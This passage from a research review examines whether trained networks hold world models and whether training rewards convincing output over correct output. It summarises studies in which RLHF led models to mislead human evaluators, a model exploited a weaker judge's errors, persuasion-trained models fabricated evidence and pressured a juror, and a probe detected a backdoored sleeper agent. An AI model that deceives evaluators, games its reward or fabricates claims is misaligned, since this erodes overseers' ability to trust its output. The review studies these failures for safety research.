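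They then trained networks on taxi trips between real pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a compass direction for every turn. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the team randomly altered the distances, and a third from random walks. Nearly all the next turns they predicted were legal, and a probe could read the taxi's location at least 91% of the time. The first network found the shortest route for 97% of the trips it had not seen.

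The compression test compares two routes that bring a taxi to the same intersection with the same destination. The same continuations are legal from there, so the network should accept the same ones after either route. The network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives each turn a probability above 1%. The distinction test compares two different situations. It takes continuations that are legal in only one of them and checks whether the network accepts them there and rejects them in the other. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The team also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's turn with a random legal one.

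| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes without detours | With a 1% chance of a detour per turn | With a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest after altering distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The 69% in the first row overstates how well the network handles detours. The shortest routes average about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about two-thirds of them have no detour. These may account for nearly all the valid routes, in which case a single detour was usually enough to make the network produce an invalid route.

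The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. It contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the network's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone do not explain the faults in the network's map.

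The first network's routes for ordinary trips would give a passenger good reason to trust it, but they were also correct, so they don't show that convincing and correct output can separate. The good routes did not mean that the network knew the streets, which suggests that its world model was partial. The theorem of Richens and colleagues guarantees a recoverable world model only for an agent that succeeds at every goal up to some depth, so it doesn't cover this network.

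Some of the low scores also reflect the training data more than a failure to learn the street map. A network trained only on efficient routes may give a legal turn away from the destination a very low probability even if it represents the street, which would lower its distinction score. The compression scores are harder to explain this way, because two routes to the same place should lead the network to the same predictions, but these scores also depend on the 1% cut-off.

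The random-walk network was trained on far more of the possible movements through the streets, and it still completed 97% of its routes when each turn had a 50% chance of a detour. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tested Li's two Othello networks. The one trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after forced changes to its moves, while the one trained on championship games did poorly on the tests and failed immediately after such changes. Ordinary text is probably more like championship games, because people choose what to write and leave out most of the sentences that a complete test of a world model would need.

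The team also gave language models a puzzle about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was 0.21. The best score among the eight models, all from 2023 and 2024, was 0.53.

Later versions of the taxi test suggest that the network's design also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains from using 48 thin layers instead of 12 wide ones, with about as many parameters. It also changed the test so that failures to plan a long trip would not look like errors in the map. Extra layers may help because tracking a position takes many steps and each layer adds only a limited amount of computation. Depth can't be the whole explanation,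 because Vafa's random-walk network already had 48 layers and scored only 0.50 on compression. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still uses the taxi test to look for broken connections that predicting single turns doesn't reveal.

### Chess against an opponent that looks for errors

Random detours find weaknesses only by chance. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and made each play against opponents that searched for legal moves the network would answer illegally. An opponent won if the network made an illegal move. The most effective opponent had access to the network's probabilities and chose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

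For the network that learned by ordinary next-token prediction from ten million random games, the share of games with an illegal reply depended heavily on the opponent:

| How the opponent chose its moves | Games in which the network moved illegally |
|---|---|
| The legal move the network itself thought likeliest | 17% |
| At random | 67% |
| To make an illegal reply as likely as possible | 97% |

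A network is sound if it never produces an illegal move after a legal sequence, and none of the 24 networks Balogh and Jelasity trained was. They tried training on all legal moves at once, and training a board probe together with the network, but neither method made any network sound. The failures found in 2024 therefore persist under other training methods. The networks were small, with 86 million parameters each, so a much larger network might fail less often.

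The opponent in the last row found gaps that ordinary play mostly missed. It resembles the questioner in the argument for the convergence view, who can always ask something the speaker hasn't prepared for. But few human judges could search for gaps as efficiently, because they can't see which mistakes a model is about to make.

The experiment also complicates the case for random training data. A network trained on 16 million human games moved illegally in only 11% of games against a random opponent, compared with the 67% in the table. It had more games to learn from, but it clearly learned a great deal about legal moves from human games.

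Another opponent chose the moves that made the board probe least accurate. This should have been an effective attack if the network relied on the board that the probe read, but it produced illegal replies in 54% of games, fewer than random moves did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the readable board plays no causal role in most of their networks. Their finding is compatible with the Othello result because they read the board from the last layer, and a network may have finished using it by then. Truth directions in a language model might likewise be readable but play no part in its answers.

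### Orbits without gravitation

A world model should also help a network with tasks it was not trained for. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets' orbits are ellipses, which let him predict their positions, but he couldn't explain why the orbits had that shape. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and applied to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits had made the same step from predicting orbits to the law that explains them.

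They trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were excellent, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which according to Newton is

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Even after seeing 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. The team also fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of other systems, and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its answers. Five samples gave five different laws. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple method that had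 access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

Predicting an orbit doesn't require calculating forces, however, as Kepler's success shows. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the network failed partly because of how it received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more closely related than any others, and the network never fully learned their order. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from its token had an *R*² of only 0.86, so the network could not reliably calculate distances.

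Liu's team used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that the network learned to recover from its own small errors. What it then learned depended on how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, its activations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the pattern reversed, and the force was readable with an *R*² of 0.999. Over a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give the next position from the last two:

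*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*) Δ*t*²

A network that sees only two positions must calculate the acceleration *a* due to gravity to predict the next position. A network that sees 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, which also gave better long-range predictions because the ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Training on prediction therefore favoured a model of the world based on the ellipse over the one physicists value most, which is based on gravity.

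This is a good explanation of how a network can predict orbits accurately but forces badly, but it doesn't fully explain the 2025 result. Liu's team gave every sun the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, whereas Vafa's network also had to infer the masses. Liu's team also relied on probes and did not repeat the test of fine-tuning the network to predict forces. The safest conclusion is that the original network had a partial model that was enough to predict orbits but could not easily be adapted to other tasks.

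The 2025 study found something similar in Othello. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had learned enough about the board to do well in training, and that knowledge also helped with some new tasks. For example, a transformer trained first on moves could say which player had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% without that training.

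Language models' training text includes Newton's law, so Vafa and colleagues also tested three reasoning models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. In the printed sample, multiplying either of the two known values shown by the squared distance from the sun gives about 0.0212, as an inverse-square law requires. Most of the models' answers were still poor. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and writing out hundreds of numbers is an awkward way to show knowledge of physics, but missing knowledge is a less plausible explanation for this failure than for the small network's.

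### Definitions that models can't apply

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) studied the gap between knowing a rule and using it. When asked, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when it had to complete a poem in that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme. Asked about the result, it recognised that the lines did not rhyme.

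Teachers trust exams because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "keystone" for a smallest set of questions that only someone who understands a concept would answer correctly. An interpretation of a concept sorts all relevant statements and examples into valid and invalid ones, and any human interpretation that is correct on the keystone is correct on all of them. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still misinterprets the concept.

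Mancoridis's team used definitions as keystones and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When they then had to use the concepts they had defined, the reported failure rates were 55% for recognising examples, 40% for creating new ones and 40% for editing existing ones. The models misclassified only about 28% of the examples, but the team doubled that rate so that guessing would score 100%.

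*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this scaling makes the results look worse. It halves all three figures to correct for that, although the study had scaled only the classification figure. Its main and stronger objection is that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone for people either, and the study has no human comparison group. Mancoridis's team replies with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, and reports that requiring several correct classifications as well as a definition improved later performance only modestly. Neither reply establishes how often people would fail the same tasks. The post also mocks the use of 40 Reddit posts as examples of psychological biases. Behavioural scientists labelled them, but deciding whether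 a story shows a particular bias is partly a matter of judgment, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

The study used defining a concept as the surface test and using it as the deeper one. Both tests measure correctness, so the gap between them becomes a gap between convincing and correct output only when a reader trusts the examples that follow because the definition was good. The study did not measure how often readers do this. Partial understanding of the concepts would also explain the failures it found as well as a separate skill at sounding knowledgeable would.

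A second experiment asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model to classify what it had written. A score of 0 means that the two answers were always consistent, and 1 means that they were no more consistent than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were far more consistent, with scores of 0.03 for o3-mini and 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1. The score doesn't distinguish a wrong example from a wrong classification, so GPT-4o's score gets worse even when it correctly identifies its own bad rhymes.

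In the one direct comparison, greater consistency did not bring much greater accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, which scored 0.13 for self-contradiction. R1 was slightly better at recognising examples and about equally good at creating them, but it failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 36% for V3. Both models date from around the start of 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the models of 2026. A reader who judged the two by looking for contradictions would have found R1 more convincing, even on editing, where it was wrong more often.

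## What happens when training rewards approval, and when it rewards correctness

A network can represent part of the world accurately and still give answers that don't match that representation. After pretraining, developers shape a model's answers largely by rewarding some and not others, so it matters whether they reward answers that people accept or answers that are right.

### Two ways to earn the same approval

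*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to explain why rewarding approval may not bring out the information a network holds. In a common version of the example, a network predicts what the cameras in a vault will show, and its developers use the predictions to choose actions meant to keep a diamond safe. Some actions protect the diamond, but others let a thief take it and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted footage looks equally good in both cases. The network may well represent the theft, because the theft affects other things it has to predict.

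The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read the network's activations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They reward it for agreeing with a person who has watched the footage. The reporter might learn to be a direct translator, which finds what the activations represent about the diamond and states it in ordinary words, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the simulator as taking only the observations from the network and reasoning from them as a human would.

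Suppose the developers train on 1,000 questions and people answer all of them correctly. Both reporters then get full marks, so the reward favours neither. If people are confidently wrong about 50 of the questions, the human simulator scores 1,000 and the direct translator scores 950. Any mistakes in the human answers therefore favour the simulator.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the neutral case to a coin flip. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has reason to expect worse odds, because training tends to find simple solutions and a model of human reasoning may be simpler than a translation of everything the network represents. ARC's *ELK prize results* considers addressing this by rewarding reporters whose answers respond more to changes in the network's state. A human simulator could defeat this by using the state as a random seed to choose among scenarios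 that fit the footage, so that its answers vary with the state without describing it.

If training produced a human simulator, improving the first network would give it more information about the diamond, but the reporter's answers would still be no more accurate than human judgment. Where human judgment was wrong, the reporter would give convincing but incorrect answers, even though the system contained the information needed for correct ones. The argument shows that this is possible, but how often it happens depends on what real training rewards and what information the trained models contain.

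### What approval did to two small models

Wen and colleagues measured the effect of RLHF on two models with 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 answered questions about long passages in the QuALITY dataset, and DeepSeek-Coder wrote code for programming problems in APPS. They fine-tuned each model on good examples before training it with RLHF. For each task, the freelancers and students described earlier judged outputs on 250 problems without knowing whether each output came from before or after RLHF.

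For the reading questions, the team trained one reward model on people's verdicts on similar arguments. They also tried a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. There weren't enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the team looked at how people check them. In a pilot, evaluators ran an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in its set. This reward matched the students' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the students matched one another (0.63), and better than the full set of tests did (0.49).

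| Task and reward | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The false positive rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which problems it failed. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong more often than chance. Approval rose by only 6 points in that case while the false positive rate rose by 24 points, so the evaluators probably also accepted fewer correct answers.

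The evaluators had a reason to be careful because the team paid more for correct verdicts. The students spent an average of 558 seconds on each of the later programs, compared with 540 before, and ran slightly more tests.

RLHF had changed the outputs in ways that defeated the evaluators' checks. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which showed evaluators that something was wrong. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more relevant. One argument about open-access journals included made-up figures for the gain to the British economy, and the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Programs written after RLHF used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so students relied on tests instead of reading the code. For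 one problem, the program written after RLHF passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout let the evaluator find the error.

Wen's team also tried to detect the wrong outputs from the model's activations. They started from a probe that other researchers had used on a "sleeper agent", a model fine-tuned to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, at separating the agent's sound programs from its flawed ones. On the RLHF model, even an improved version of the probe did little better than chance.

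This result gives no support to the idea that the model represented the right answer internally and concealed it, though another probe might have found some knowledge of its errors. A probe can detect the sleeper agent's switch to bad code because the model learned to make that switch on a signal. There is no such switch to detect in a model that has failed to identify a bug in its program.

### A reward that could not depend on the truth

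The most serious criticism of the experiment concerns the information the models were given. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, read the code and found two features that the original paper doesn't mention. During training, the reading model received only the first few hundred tokens of passages that average about 5,000 tokens. The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but no part of the passage.

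Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and it classified 88.6% of those in the training set as insufficient. If the model could only guess between two answers in those cases, its accuracy could reach at most about 11% + 89%/2, or 56%. Accuracy was therefore almost certain to stay flat whatever the reward. When they repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. Doing so doesn't lower the reward if the reward model can't distinguish the right letter from the wrong one.

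They then changed the setup for the general reward model. They gave both the model and the reward model the whole passage, switched to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and had the model reason before answering. Their prompts also described a check that marks which quotations appear word for word in the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

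In another run they kept the new model and prompts but removed the full passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passages accounts for most of the gain. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This contradicts their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the pattern, since changing the model or the prompts was enough to remove it.

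The original team replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They also said that shortened inputs are common in widely used training software. Withholding the passage is a reasonable way to model hurried raters, though the team should have said so in the paper. But the use of shortened inputs elsewhere doesn't make the result typical of RLHF in general, because a developer who wants correct answers has good reason to give the model the text the questions are about.

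Chandna's team did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong after the team's training had become more convincing. The team also tested only one of the three settings. The programming task's setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the team would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

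The human judgments in the original study are still good evidence of what happens when a model can't find the correct answer and its reward can't depend on correctness, so that it can only learn how to argue. They are much weaker evidence that RLHF has the same effect when both the model and its judge have the relevant text.

### The same model under two rewards

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by putting everything needed to solve the task in the prompt, so the judge lacked only ability. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition-style mathematics. In one condition, the reward was the approval of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. In another, the reward came from a program that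 compared the final answer with a known one.

The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself, and the model being trained started slightly below that. When training rewarded the judge's approval, the model's accuracy rose to a peak of 72.6%, then fell while its reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts became less related to whether the answers were right as the model learned which mistakes the judge would accept. Accuracy peaked at 77.3% when the reward instead came from checking whether the answers were correct.

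Training on a weaker judge's approval first produced more than half as much improvement as training on true answers, then began to do harm. Solving more problems was a good way to win votes at first, but later it was easier to exploit the judge's errors. Even with the same model, judge and problems, whether approval and correctness rose together depended on how long training went on. A developer without an answer key can't tell when correctness has peaked, because the reward looks good throughout.

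The team also had a second copy of the model act as a critic, which tried to persuade the judge that the solution was wrong and earned the share of the votes that the solver lost. Adding the critic raised peak accuracy to 74.7% and largely prevented the later decline. In the earlier calculation about speakers and judges, the critic increases the share of errors that the judge catches. But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its criticisms grew long and it won on almost every problem, including those that the solver had answered correctly.

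### Training a model to win an argument

Some developers want a model to be persuasive, for example when it negotiates prices. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to persuade using 1,221 criminal cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. After each of its three speeches, another language model, playing a juror, gave a probability of conviction. The reward was the total increase in that probability plus a small bonus for correct formatting. It was calculated the same way whether or not the evidence supported a conviction.

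The models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned quickly. When the juror began at a probability of 0.1, the smaller model raised that probability by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after 100 steps. Claims with no basis in the evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also distorted real evidence more often and pressured the juror with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". They fabricated more when selling a house and giving nutrition advice too, two tasks they had not trained on.

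Wei's team tested whether the models could recognise that their claims were false. They extracted fabricated claims and had models from different stages of training say whether each was a true fact about the case. Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, but the later models were worse at recognising them, and worse still when they had to answer mid-speech as the prosecutor. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication was error rather than deliberate deception. But every claim in the test was false, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would have shown the same decline.

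The attempts to correct the models give further evidence on separability. When the researchers also trained the models to recognise fabrications, the models became nearly perfect at it, but the number of dishonest or coercive strategies they used per trial barely changed. When the researchers instead subtracted a penalty from the reward for each such strategy, the number fell by more than half, but the models did not get significantly better at recognising fabrications. The penalty also limited persuasion. With the penalty and a prompt that explained which strategies were acceptable, the smaller model's effect on the juror grew by only 27.3%.

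The first of these results resembles ARC's thought experiment. The model could identify false claims, but the reward didn't train it to avoid making them. The earlier shop-assistant experiment with the Bullshit Index found a similar gap between a model's claims and its multiple-choice answers. In the juror experiment, however, the juror and the auditor that counted the fabrications were copies of the same language model, so the results don't establish how human jurors would have reacted.

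### Rewards for correct answers

If training can separate convincing output from correct output, it should also be able to raise accuracy without raising approval. Wen and colleagues tested this in an appendix. They trained the same two models, but rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. People then judged the outputs on 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness increased, but approval rose only slightly or fell, depending on the task. The false positive rate rose much less than it had under the approval rewards.

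On the reading questions, evaluators often chose "unsure" because the model's arguments were poor. The reward had depended only on the letter the model chose, so training had not improved its arguments. On the programming problems, the reward checked the same output that people judged, and evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. Part of the gap on the reading task therefore comes from rewarding the letter but asking people to judge the argument.

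DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025, is the best-known large model trained with such rewards. DeepSeek rewarded a pretrained model for right answers in mathematics and programming, and for putting its reasoning and its answer between the required markers. The reward did not depend on whether a person could follow the reasoning. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

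For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company began training with examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. It reported that this reward made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance. It also used a reward model trained on human preferences, but only near the end of training, because longer training on it led the model to exploit it.

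R1-Zero shows that a model can become more accurate without becoming more readable. But DeepSeek did not measure how often readers accepted the answers, and a short, correct final answer may still convince a reader who ignores the reasoning. Kirchner's team at OpenAI measured people's judgments and found that people had trouble checking the solutions of a model trained only for right answers.

To make correct solutions easier to check, the team trained models against each other in a game. A small model called the verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover was rewarded for writing correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for writing wrong solutions that it accepted. The team repeated this over several rounds, training each new verifier on earlier provers' solutions. Over these rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and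 the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

The helpful prover was somewhat less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. The sneaky prover shows that training can also make wrong solutions more convincing when that is what it rewards. Like the informed deceiver in Plato's *Phaedrus*, the sneaky prover probably still draws on knowledge of the subject, in this case mathematical ability, since a model that can solve a problem is better able to plant an error that is hard to spot.

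### Adding rewards and multiplying them

Developers usually want answers that are both correct and well presented, so they combine a reward for each. Let *c* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *f* be a score between 0 and 1 for format or readability. An added reward, *c* + 0.1*f*, gives a wrong answer up to 0.1 for its presentation. One common form of multiplied reward, *c*(1 + 0.1*f*), gives every wrong answer 0.

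| Answer | Added reward | Multiplied reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, well formatted | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Correct, badly formatted | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | 0 | 0 |

The 0.1 looks harmless, because a correct answer is worth ten times as much. But many developers now use a training method called GRPO, in which the size of a reward matters only in comparison with other attempts at the same problem. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, give the formula. If *μ* is the average reward in a group of attempts and *σ* is its standard deviation, an attempt with reward *R* pushes the model by

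*A* = (*R* − *μ*) / *σ*

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem that is too hard for it, and all four are wrong but two are well formatted. With the added reward, the attempts get 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.05 and the standard deviation *σ* is 0.05, so *A* is +1 for the well-formatted attempts and −1 for the others. Dividing by *σ* cancels the weight of 0.1, so a weight of 0.001 would give the same result. The model is therefore trained at full strength to present wrong answers well on problems it can't solve. With the multiplied reward, all four attempts get 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

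The format reward probably did little harm in R1-Zero's training. The required markers are easy to produce, and once every attempt includes them, the format term is the same for all attempts and drops out of *A*. A reward for sounding clear or authoritative would take longer to drop out, because an attempt could nearly always score higher.

Mohsin's team had a related problem when they tried to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the evidence. Their reward was a weighted sum of separate terms. Two terms rewarded answers for resisting pressure and matching the evidence but did not rule out noncommittal answers, so the team added a third. Hedged, agreeable answers could still score moderately well on all three, so they added a penalty for those. The final version, which also has a correctness term for factual questions, reduced sycophancy in all five models they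 trained.

They say that each reward term controls an independent behaviour, which seems too strong. The terms for resisting pressure and following evidence both use one classifier's estimates of whether an answer contradicts or supports a reference answer. Those two estimates and the estimate for "neutral" must sum to 1. The correctness term has the same formula as the evidence term. Their experiment shows that developers can reduce sycophancy by adding rewards, but it is weak evidence that the behaviours are separate.

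Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes the same problem from a practitioner's perspective. In one of his training runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When a combination of several rewards fails this way, he advises making the other rewards depend on correctness. But he recommends partial credit when a model never gets an answer right, because a reward that is always 0 teaches it nothing. This is the main argument for adding rewards together, and it explains why developers accept the risk that the total will rise while accuracy falls.

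Multiplication also requires a value for *c*. For a legal opinion or a medical explanation, a developer may have only a judge's verdict to use instead. The product then rewards readable answers that the judge accepts, whether or not they are correct.

### One capability or two

Wen's two experiments have the form of a double dissociation, since each reward raised the measure it targeted with little or no gain in the other. Convincing and correct output can therefore be separated in training, at least in small models and for judges with little time. The results don't establish that the models have two separate capabilities, because changing the reward is a much less specific intervention than damaging one part of a brain.

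Suppose a model has a single body of knowledge and many ways to present its answers. An approval reward rises with better knowledge and better presentation, so training improves whichever is easier to improve at the time. In Kenton's experiment, accuracy improved first, and then the model learned to exploit the judge. In Wen's reading task, the answer usually wasn't in the text, which left only the argument to improve. A correctness reward depends only on knowledge, so presentation is free to change, as it did in R1-Zero. Two imperfect rewards acting on one capability would produce all of these results.

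This explanation makes presentation sound more trivial than it was. The programming model learned to write code that passed the tests people were likely to try, and the reading model learned to keep a false argument consistent throughout. Both skills go beyond layout and require some knowledge of how the judge checks an answer, which is different from knowledge of the subject and can improve separately.

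The trade-offs between the two goals also count against both extreme positions. Rewarding right answers made solutions harder to check, which should not have happened if convincing and correct answers came from exactly the same capability. Rewarding readability reduced accuracy, though only slightly in DeepSeek's case. This suggests that the two abilities have something in common, but the evidence about the network's internal organisation is weak because some of the loss of accuracy may come from competition within a single reward.

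Wei's two attempts to correct the persuasive models come closest to a clean double dissociation, because each changed its own target and left the other's target almost unchanged. They separate having the knowledge that a claim is false from not making the claim. A model may therefore have all the knowledge needed for a correct answer and still give a convincing wrong one, if nothing in its training connects that knowledge to its output.

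## Whether truth and presentation are represented separately inside a model

If a model can contain the information needed for a right answer and still write a wrong one, that information should be detectable in its activations. Researchers have looked for a truth direction, a line through activation space with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other. They have also looked for directions that control how an answer sounds.

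### How to find a truth direction

Later studies build on the procedure in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Some earlier truth probes from other teams had failed on statements containing the word "not", so they had probably learned something that only tends to accompany truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore collected matched sets of simple, uncontroversial statements about cities and their countries, Spanish words and their English meanings, and the relative sizes of numbers, along with negated versions of the statements about cities and words.

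To find where in the network to look, they gave a LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion parameters a prompt ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and a second prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and one layer at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the model's answer from "false" towards "true". Some of the activations that moved the answer were at the city's name, and others already encoded the answer. A third group, between these two, was at the statement's last word and full stop, where the network has processed the whole statement but not yet answered. This seemed the most likely place for the model to summarize whether the statement is true.

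Finding the direction then takes one subtraction. If μ⁺ is the average activation over the true statements and μ⁻ the average over the false ones, the direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The more common method is logistic regression, which searches for the boundary that best separates the two groups. It can classify statements better than the difference of means but give a worse direction for changing truth alone. Suppose an activation had only two numbers. A true statement contributes (1, 0) and a false one (−1, 0), while an unrelated feature, such as how formal the wording is, adds (*f*, *f*), with *f* varying widely from one statement to the next. The difference of means is (2, 0), exactly the change from false to true. Logistic regression gives (1, −1), which classifies every statement correctly because subtracting the second number from the first cancels *f*. But adding (1, −1) to the activation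 of a false statement makes it true and also lowers its formality by 1.

In the larger models, the directions carried over between topics. A probe trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy.

Marks and Tegmark also checked that their probes were detecting truth rather than plausible text. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2 rates France as the most likely country, which makes the statement false. Across the negated translations, the probability the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to a statement correlated at −0.89 with its truth. They built another probe from text that was unrelated to facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. On datasets where plausibility and truth conflict, this probe did worse than chance at identifying true statements.

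The steering test checked whether adding each direction to the activations of false translations made the model label them true. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it did true ones.

| Source of the direction | Method | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.81 |
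| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Steering with the truth direction works, but so does steering with the plausibility direction in the third row, even though that direction is a bad classifier of truth. This may be because truth and plausibility have a correlation of 0.95 in the translations without "not", so moving a statement towards either would look much the same. For steering true statements towards false, the plausibility direction did clearly worse (0.54 and 0.27) than the truth direction (0.97 and 0.95). The classification results therefore separate truth from plausibility better than the steering results do. Neither set of results separates truth from what most people believe, because every statement in the main datasets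 is uncontroversial.

### Why predicting text would produce one

Pretraining doesn't directly reward truth, so it isn't obvious why a network would represent it. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that false statements tend to occur together. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say the Earth is flat, so a network that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

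Their evidence from real text is thin. In 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked 2.1% of the events that had a definite label as certainly false, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a planned strike would be labeled "false" in an article that accurately reports it never took place.

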